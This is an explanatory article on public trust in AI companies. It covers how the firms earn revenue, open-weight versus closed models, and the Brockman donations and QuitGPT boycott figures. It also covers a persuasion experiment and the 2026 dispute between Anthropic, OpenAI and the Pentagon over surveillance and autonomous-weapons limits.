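# Public trust in AI companies after disputes over open-weight models, political money and changed promises

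## AI companies, open weights and the measurement of trust

Public trust in AI companies is the willingness of users, software developers and citizens to depend on the firms that build artificial intelligence, even though outsiders can check little of what those firms do. It became openly disputed in 2025 and 2026, when critics attacked the companies over executives' political donations, a Pentagon contract, lobbying, altered product terms, revised promises and whether governments should restrict models that anyone can download. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions or pledged to do so. How much these reactions matter depends on where the companies get their money and how one defines trust.

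### How the companies earn their money

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training the program on vast amounts of text and other data. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google, the maker of Gemini; and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also trains large models and has released some of them for download. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users.

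Individuals mostly pay by subscription. Claude's Pro plan costs $20 a month, and its Max plans, which allow heavier use, cost $100 or $200. Developers who want a model inside their own software use an API, which lets one program call another. They pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. Larger firms sign contracts that combine seats for their staff with metered use. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the cheaper tiers of ChatGPT. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement. Google sells access to Gemini and puts Gemini features into its office software, and its AI answers also appear to have helped its search advertising, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

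The revenue mix differs a good deal between companies. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took 79% of its revenue from metered use and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra's summary of its accounts. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put consumer and business revenue at half each in November, according to a Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). A consumer boycott is therefore a bigger threat to OpenAI than to Anthropic. If a tenth of each company's individual subscribers cancelled, and they spent about as much as the rest, OpenAI would lose up to 5% of its revenue and Anthropic about 2%.

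Anthropic has more to fear from losing large customers than small ones. About 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000 over twelve months, supplied 74% of its revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and that nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also needs the trust of its staff. It told investors that many of them joined for its safety mission and that it could lose staff if they felt it was not living up to its values.

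Revenue is a poor way to rank AI companies by public favour. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, pointed out that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Journalists also quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November, although four quarters at its third-quarter level would total only about $40 billion.

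### Open-weight and closed models

People can use a closed model only through its maker's app or paid interface. The weights stay on servers that the maker or its cloud partners control. A developer sends text and receives text back, needs no special hardware, and usually gets the most capable systems available. But the maker sets the price, can watch for misuse and refuse requests, and may alter or retire the model that the developer's product depends on.

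An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It is not necessarily open source, since the maker may keep the training data and code private. A developer can train the model further on private data, keep every query in-house, and use the same version for as long as it is useful, but must still pay to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most developers who want a model of that size rent it from a hosting firm. Fireworks, an American host, offers Kimi K3 on US servers and keeps none of the data that customers send. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Kimi model.

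The same freedom worries people who study misuse. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wrote that makers of open-weight models can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release.

Distillation means training one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. It takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei argued that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, and Amodei says many of the companies involved release open-weight models. A closed lab can therefore have to compete with a cheaper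 product trained partly on its own model's answers.

A closed lab would gain from restrictions on open models because those models hold down its prices. Any hosting firm may offer the same downloaded file, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. That price limits what a closed lab can charge for any task the open model does well enough. Amodei conceded that barring US businesses from using these models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but denied that this was his aim or that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. The gain is also limited. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investment-data firm PitchBook, argues that open-weight models narrow the gap on test scores but do not replace the support and integration that large customers pay for. A commercial interest in a rule is a reason to look closely at what a company lobbies for, but it does not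 establish that the company lobbied for the rule.

### Ability, goodwill and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Much research on trust in organisations starts from this model. The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Someone who types a medical worry into a chatbot is vulnerable in this sense, and so is a firm that builds its product on another company's API.

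How much one party trusts another depends partly on temperament, since some people trust more readily than others, and partly on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company may be excellent at building models that write code but poor at keeping data safe. Benevolence means that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity means that it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable.

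Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, a company has integrity if it acts on its principles and the person judging it finds those principles acceptable. A firm that openly pursued profit at all costs would be consistent, but it would not count as high in integrity unless the person judging it accepted that principle. Anger at an executive's political donation is often an objection to the principle itself. A company that promises one thing and does another fails on consistency instead, and companies that advertise their principles are more exposed to this charge. Anthropic, for example, states in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public-benefit purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, which gives critics a standard to quote back at it.

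The three beliefs can vary independently, and doubt about any one of them may undermine trust. For example, a programmer who pays $200 a month for a coding assistant might find that it fixes bugs faster than anything else she has tried, and give it top marks in a product survey. She might keep paying even though she expects its maker to tighten the usage limits once she relies on it and doesn't believe what the company tells her about the use of her data. She thinks highly of the company's ability but not of its integrity.

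Her payments may not reflect trust. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation because people can cooperate with parties they distrust when an outside control protects them or they lack an alternative. Habit and the cost of switching can also keep customers who don't trust a company. By the PitchBook analysts' estimate, a company loses half of a lead in test scores within six to twelve months, while the cost of switching lasts because customers have built Claude's coding tool into the systems that test and release their software. However, few customers would have to break a contract to leave. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

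Applying the model to companies requires some caution, because it was designed to explain one individual's trust in another inside an organisation and deliberately leaves out trust as a broad social phenomenon. Goodwill fits worst, since it implies some personal attachment, which a company can hardly have to each of a billion users. In the model, integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have much direct experience of each other's goodwill. Most people never get beyond that stage with an AI company, which may be why the disputes are so often about principles and promises.

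### What each kind of evidence counts

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from behaviour. Opinion polls with well-drawn samples can represent a whole country, including people who have never used a chatbot, but it is typically unclear what respondents are judging. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that most people treat "AI" as a single category and hold one firm's failure against every AI company. His essay is commentary and cites few sources, but if he is right, a single answer about trust in "AI companies" may reflect a chatbot's mistake, a news story about another firm and the respondent's fear of losing their job.

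Pledges come closer to action. A campaign such as QuitGPT, which has urged people since early 2026 to cancel and delete ChatGPT, can publish a running total of people who have joined. But these people select themselves, and the campaign may not check whether they had an account, paid for it, or closed it. A large total is good evidence that the campaign reached many sympathetic people, but it doesn't reliably show how many customers the company lost.

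Market-research firms estimate how many people download and delete an app each day. These counts record what people did, but a large percentage change can involve a small share of the app's users. Suppose that 2,000 people delete an app on an ordinary day and 6,000 on the day after a scandal. Deletions have risen 200% day over day, but if ten million people have the app, the extra 4,000 deletions amount to 0.04% of them. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription, and the person may keep using the service in a web browser.

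The usual source of data on paid subscriptions is a receipt panel, a group of consumers who let a research firm see their card or email receipts. The firm can follow the same people for months and calculate retention, the share of subscribers at a starting date who are still subscribed at a later one. Panels are therefore the best of these sources for distinguishing a brief protest from a lasting departure. However, people who agree to share their receipts may differ from those who refuse, and panels miss free users and anyone whose employer pays. Panels also reveal cancellations late, because a cancellation appears only as a missing next payment, up to a month later on a monthly plan and up to a year later on an annual one.

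Developers' spending involves the most money and is the easiest to misread, because volume, price and the number of customers all change at once. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, publishes rankings by tokens processed, but cautions that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending. Claude Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a developer who moves a job from the first to the second cuts the bill by 80% without leaving Anthropic or using fewer tokens. Growth in spending can also hide the loss of customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent earlier, usually a year before, at about 900%. Ten customers who each spent $1 would produce that figure if all ten now spent $9, or if five had left because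 they no longer trusted the company and the other five now spent $18 each.

### Two events in the same week

Even a perfect count of cancellations doesn't show why subscribers left. Suppose a company normally loses 1,000 subscribers a day. On Monday it signs an unpopular contract, on Tuesday a rival releases a better model, and by Friday it is losing 1,800 a day. The contract and the rival's model together account for the extra 800 cancellations a day, but the count is consistent with any split between them.

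Separating the effects of the contract and the rival's new model requires a group of people who were exposed to only one of them. If the new model is not yet on sale in another country, and cancellations there rise by 30%, one might attribute 300 of the 800 extra cancellations at home to the contract and 500 to the new model. That calculation assumes that people abroad objected to the contract as much as people at home, which is doubtful if the contract was with the home country's army. Asking people why they left may also mislead, because principle is a more flattering reason to give than a better product. And some will have left only because the contract angered them and the new model gave them an alternative, so there is no correct way to divide their cancellations between the two.

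The same problem arises over longer periods. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a run of models that users disliked, the data-retention terms of its Fable model, a strong competing model from OpenAI and, by some accounts, the season. Anthropic also cut prices, which by its own estimate reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without the cuts, the same usage would have produced growth of about 52%, so they explain little of the drop. Over the same months OpenAI regained momentum, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Of these causes, only data retention is obviously connected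 to trust, and the revenue figures do not show how much of the change it explains.

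## Donations to Trump's super PAC and the QuitGPT boycott

The Independent, citing NBC News's analysis of federal records, reported that OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. on the same day in September 2025. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC that supports President Donald Trump. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The couple also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. According to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, Brockman's largest federal contribution before that September was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

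### The size of the gifts

MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brockmans' $25 million was about a quarter of that. But the filing behind the total only runs through 22 December, according to Schouten's *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*.

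The committee's reports to the Federal Election Commission give a slightly higher total for July to December. MAGA Inc. (2025) reported receipts of $176.9 million from January to June, and NOTUS counted just over $289 million for the whole year, which leaves about $112 million for the second half. The cash balances are consistent with this. The committee had $196.1 million at the end of June and $304.4 million on 1 January (MAGA Inc., 2026), so it must have taken in at least $108 million in between. The Brockmans therefore supplied about 22% of the money for the second half and just under 9% for the year.

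Some critics overstated the couple's rank among donors. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman wrote in the Guardian that Brockman was Trump's largest donor of the last cycle. The Irish Examiner also ran the article, as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* called Brockman the biggest donor to MAGA Inc. in 2025. But NOTUS found that Foris DAX, the company behind the Crypto.com exchange, had given $30 million. The Brockmans were ahead of it only in the second half of the year. The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026) reported that the investor Jeff Yass gave $15 million in 2025. That is more than either Brockman gave alone.

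Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave far less, donating $1 million to the fund for Trump's 2025 inauguration. ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the gift was personal. Channels TV later reported the donation from the inaugural committee's disclosures. Altman gave about 0.4% of the $239 million the committee raised, and Amazon and Meta each gave at least as much as he did from company funds. Ethical Consumer repeated a QuitGPT claim that the Brockmans' gift was 26 times the next largest from a major AI company. Their $25 million is 25 times a $1 million gift, and the campaign seems to have reached 26 by adding Altman's $1 million.

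### Personal money and the company's mission

OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". It acknowledges that such gifts can raise questions about what the company believes, and promises to be open about any change in its approach. No evidence contradicts the claim about company money, and a ChatGPT subscriber's $20 goes to OpenAI rather than to MAGA Inc.

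Brockman's explanations make the separation between his donations and OpenAI less clear. In a post on X on New Year's Eve, he wrote that he and his wife wanted to support "policies that advance American innovation", and praised the Trump administration for engaging directly with AI developers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, a hostile account of his later interview with Wired, reports that he said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Bregman reported that Brockman also told Wired the donations served OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. If the company's president believes his gifts further its mission, customers can reasonably treat them as evidence of how he will help run it, regardless of who paid for them.

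Critics also pointed to what the industry wanted from Trump. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that sought to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, and Schouten noted that OpenAI executives had been among those arguing against a patchwork of state laws. The order came three months after the gift, but the timing is weak evidence of influence because Trump had already championed the industry. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, argues that multimillion-dollar donations harm faith in democracy even if they only appear to buy influence.

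A Trump supporter may admire the principle behind the gifts, so whether they count against OpenAI's integrity depends partly on politics. QuitGPT's organisers also accuse the company of inconsistency, saying it was founded as a nonprofit to build AI for humanity but ended up "funding MAGA", though the money came from its president rather than the company.

### How QuitGPT began

A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers started the campaign after the donations became public, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers described its first weeks in an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information of public interest, published as *Raving Against the Machine*. They thought the Brockman gift should have been a huge story, and found that friends who heard about it were willing to switch to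 another chatbot. They said their first Instagram post got 20 million views. In February 2026, Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that the actor Mark Ruffalo had shared the campaign.

The campaign had other complaints from early on. One was that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, used a tool built on OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants' résumés. This connection became more contentious in January 2026, when federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis. The organisers also blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises and accused OpenAI's leaders of "lies, deception and recklessness", according to Futurism. When OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply the Pentagon, the campaign objected to that too.

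A long list of grievances attracts more people to a boycott but makes it harder to tell why they joined. Futurism describes Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer who cancelled his subscription after learning of Brockman's gift. He called it "the straw that broke the camel's back", which implies that he already had other reasons to leave. If a different grievance had come last, he might have named that one instead.

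The organisers say they are not against AI. They want OpenAI's executives to commit to ending all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. They also want the company to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say they will end the boycott only when someone has verified that OpenAI has met these demands. OpenAI could write the limits on surveillance and weapons into its contracts. It has less control over the donations because, by its own account, its staff are free to give as they like. Brockman and Altman would have to agree as individuals, or the company would have to forbid such donations as a condition of senior jobs.

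### Sign-ups, shares and cancellations

QuitGPT's totals grew from thousands to millions within months, but they measure different things. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives the 2.5 million figure, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* gives the four million. A footnote in an unofficial copy of QuitGPT's February page describes the 700,000 figure.

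| When (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges to quit | TechRadar | None; described as hard to verify |
| February | 700,000 | People who joined on the website or shared the campaign on social media | QuitGPT | None |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott | FOX 4 | None |
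| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social-media share counts and app data | Tom's Guide | None |
| After the Pentagon deal | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media and the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* | None; marked as unverified |
| After the Pentagon deal | 200,000 | Subscriptions that the organisers estimate they caused people to cancel | *Raving Against the Machine* | None; marked as unverified |

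Someone who shares five posts may appear in a share count five times. If the 17,000 pledges and the larger total of 700,000 cover roughly the same weeks, only about one in forty people in the larger total had pledged. Tom's Guide reported in the same month that organisers claimed "tens of thousands" of sign-ups, which would make the proportion higher but still small.

Others often dropped the distinction when they repeated the numbers. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026, updated in November) describes the 700,000 as people who had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. Psst.org's introduction to its interview with the organisers says the campaign mobilised more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions, but in the interview the organisers estimate about 200,000 cancellations. The lower number is more plausible, but the organisers did not explain how they reached it or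 how they knew that those subscribers would otherwise have stayed.

They also said the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, so the claimed loss is about 31 times the lost annual revenue. The figure looks like it was calculated from an assumed valuation rather than observed.

The larger totals are an especially poor measure of how people reacted to the donations, because only the February figures predate the Pentagon agreement. The campaign's count more than tripled around the time of that dispute, and the people who joined in March may have cared about the donations, the agreement or both.

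### An experiment with Altman's donations

People choose whether to join a boycott, so its totals can't show whether news of a donation reduces trust. A better test is to choose at random who learns of the donation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a similar test with 2,144 Americans in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with quotas for party, age and sex.

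Every participant held at least one of six beliefs that the researchers classed as economic misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' consensus without making anything up, and rated the belief again.

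Before the conversation, the researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The general-caution group read that AI systems may be biased, with no mention of a direction.
- The light-warning group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The strong-warning group read a firmer version of that warning, along with facts about Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

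In the strong-warning group, Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. The researchers used only real donations, statements and photographs.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, compared with 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%), respectively. The general caution made almost no difference. In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% in the strong-warning group.

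Most of this effect does not depend on Altman's donations, since the light warning had nearly as large an effect without mentioning him. The difference between the two warnings is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it is real, the donations may not explain it, because the strong warning also stated that skewed data "causes" slanted answers, while the light one stated that it "may cause" them. No group read about the donations alone. The experiment is good evidence that people resist a chatbot they believe favours the other party, but it provides little evidence of how much an executive's donations add to that belief.

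The effect on trust was smaller than the effect on persuasion. After the conversation, participants who had seen the strong warning trusted chatbots like ChatGPT to give them reliable information 0.10 standard deviations less (0.04 to 0.17), which would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about the 46th percentile. The warning also lowered their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 standard deviations. The trust question was about the reliability of chatbots, so it is closer to a measure of trust in their ability than in their integrity, and it doesn't single out OpenAI. Participants answered minutes after reading the warning, and the researchers did not check later whether the effect lasted or whether anyone cancelled a subscription.

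The transcripts show that participants who read the strong warning stayed interested, writing more and arguing more than the control group, as one would expect of people defending their side. The warning's effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), so it is doubtful that only Trump's opponents care about a chatbot's politics. An AI company whose executives became known for large gifts to Democrats might have the same problem with Republicans.

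### Whether narrow, easy boycotts succeed

Bregman argued that QuitGPT could do serious damage because the most effective boycotts in history had one clear target, and good alternatives made them easy to join. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, he wrote, and its competitors are as good or better. In his view, campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because leaving Facebook meant losing photographs and contacts, and many Americans could hardly manage without Amazon.

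Bregman's examples fit his rule unevenly. The Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who boycotted the city's buses in 1955 had a narrow target, but their boycott was hard because they had to walk or drive to work for 381 days. Their success suggests that a committed community can sustain a hard boycott. The other successful boycotts he cites, against Nestlé from 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, fit better. But a list of successes cannot establish the rule, because it leaves out any narrow and easy boycotts that failed.

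In 2020, critics called for a boycott of Goya, an American food company, after its chief executive praised Trump. The target was narrow and shoppers could easily switch brands, but Trump's supporters could just as easily buy Goya, and they urged one another to do so. Such a counter-campaign can cancel out a boycott or even raise sales. Bud Light was more vulnerable because many of its regular drinkers objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer. A boycott's success therefore seems to depend on how many existing customers agree with it, as well as how easily they can leave.

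On that point, ChatGPT may be closer to Bud Light than to Goya. QuitGPT's February page described ChatGPT's users as young and progressive, though the campaign had a motive to see them that way. Trump's supporters could have responded by subscribing, but a subscription costs $20 a month, more than a can of Goya beans.

The ease of leaving ChatGPT is also a disadvantage for the organisers, since a customer who can leave in ten seconds can come back almost as quickly. Alberto reported in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a newsletter article from early March 2026, that one in five chatbot users has more than one chatbot app installed. A MediaPost columnist who left in protest had already been using Claude's free version. ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% in January 2026. Nearly all of that fall came before the boycott, so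 ordinary competition was already taking ChatGPT's users. Bregman reasonably took the fall as a sign of weakness that a boycott could exploit.

Scott Galloway, a business commentator who launched a wider campaign to cancel technology subscriptions, was less hopeful about boycotts in general. "Most don't work," he told Fortune (2026), and he called one-day strikes "more cinematic than they are effective". His campaign's website estimated that it had diverted about $248 million a year from its targets, but Fortune did not verify the figure. QuitGPT's organisers say that he later narrowed his campaign to ChatGPT, partly because of theirs. This is weak evidence that he came to agree with Bregman about narrow targets, but it does not show that narrowing worked.

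### The cost of ten million departures

Alberto worked out what a very successful boycott would cost OpenAI. Suppose that ten million people leave ChatGPT, four times the number QuitGPT claimed at the time, and that 5% of them pay $20 a month:

10,000,000 × 5% = 500,000 lost subscribers

500,000 × $20 = $10 million a month, or $120 million a year

OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion of revenue in 2026, so the loss would be 0.4% of the target. Alberto's figure of 0.33% is an arithmetic error. The company's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by November, and the same loss would be 0.24% of that.

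The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% were subscribers. That is close to the share of all ChatGPT users who pay, since Alberto reported about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users. But people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions may be more likely than average to have one. If 20% of the ten million were subscribers, the loss would be $480 million a year, or 1.6% of the target. At the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations, it would be $48 million, or 0.16%. Even if all 4.5 million claimed participants had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $1.08 billion a year, or 3.6%.

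These sums assume that the subscribers stay away for a year and that nobody replaces them. They also leave out free users, who cost money to serve but may see advertisements. If the boycott kept growing and OpenAI lost another 500,000 subscribers every month for a year, its revenue would be $780 million lower over that year, including $120 million in the twelfth month.

Alberto also compared the boycott with a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues on how a committed minority can overturn a social convention. In groups of about 20 people, the minority usually failed when it made up less than a quarter of the group and succeeded at about a quarter. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people, 90 times the total QuitGPT claimed in early March. But as Alberto acknowledged, the threshold may not apply to products. People in the experiment had to coordinate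 with one another, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude or Gemini whether or not anyone else does.

An institution's contract can be worth thousands of individual subscriptions. The organisers say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20-a-month plans to remove as much revenue.

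## The Pentagon dispute and the switch from ChatGPT to Claude

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. The government banned Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the military. That weekend, Americans deleted ChatGPT at several times the usual rate, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. Both companies had publicly endorsed the same limits, so critics treated the dispute as a test of which company would keep to them.

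### The refusal and the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won a one-year contract with the same ceiling a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

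According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

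*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for Anthropic's two limits. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. His argument about surveillance was that the law already allows the government to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent this.

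Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two sides therefore disagreed more about what the law already forbids and whether a supplier may add its own limits than about which uses were acceptable.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon offered new wording on the last night, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune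 (2026) that its legal language would let the military ignore the safeguards at will.

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

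### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) had just reported a memo in which Altman said he would seek a contract that excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. But the contract he signed allowed "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected.

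OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI would enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field that might control a weapon. It would also operate its own classifiers, programs that screen requests and can block them, and staff with security clearances would monitor the work. The contract also cited the current laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said this would hold the Pentagon to those rules even if the government later changed them.

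Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, added that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). She said Anthropic depended on such policies because it had reduced or removed other safeguards in its classified models. The court record partly supports her criticism. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

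OpenAI's critics focused on the contract's wording. It barred AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies, and that the published text did not require it to follow the current one forever. He thought the surveillance clauses did seem to bind it to existing interpretations of the law. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on AI alignment, called the added restrictions "window dressing". OpenAI published only part of the contract, saying government rules prevented it from releasing the rest, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

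Data bought from brokers was the clearest gap. In a public question-and-answer session that weekend, Mulligan said OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". On 2 March the company published new language prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides had accepted the changes but not yet signed them.

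Altman conceded that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered" (TechRadar). The new language closed much of the gap, but it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which leaves room to argue about information on Americans that the military gathers incidentally. The amendment is evidence that OpenAI responded to criticism, and that it had been too quick to assure the public on 28 February that the deal could not enable mass surveillance.

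Altman said he had acted in haste to calm a conflict that threatened the whole industry. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and Altman publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic. These actions make it harder to argue that he was simply taking a rival's business, but they did not calm the conflict, since Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

Some objections came from inside the industry. Before the deal, many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter. Staff of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

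### Whether Anthropic's refusal was costly

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, were sceptical of both companies. They called Anthropic's stance "primarily posturing" and argued that, because the leading models perform about equally, a reputation for morality could well be worth more than the lost contracts. Anthropic had become a partner of the surveillance company Palantir in 2024 and accepted the Pentagon's money in 2025. They also thought the Pentagon was entitled to buy products that met its needs, and objected only to its threats.

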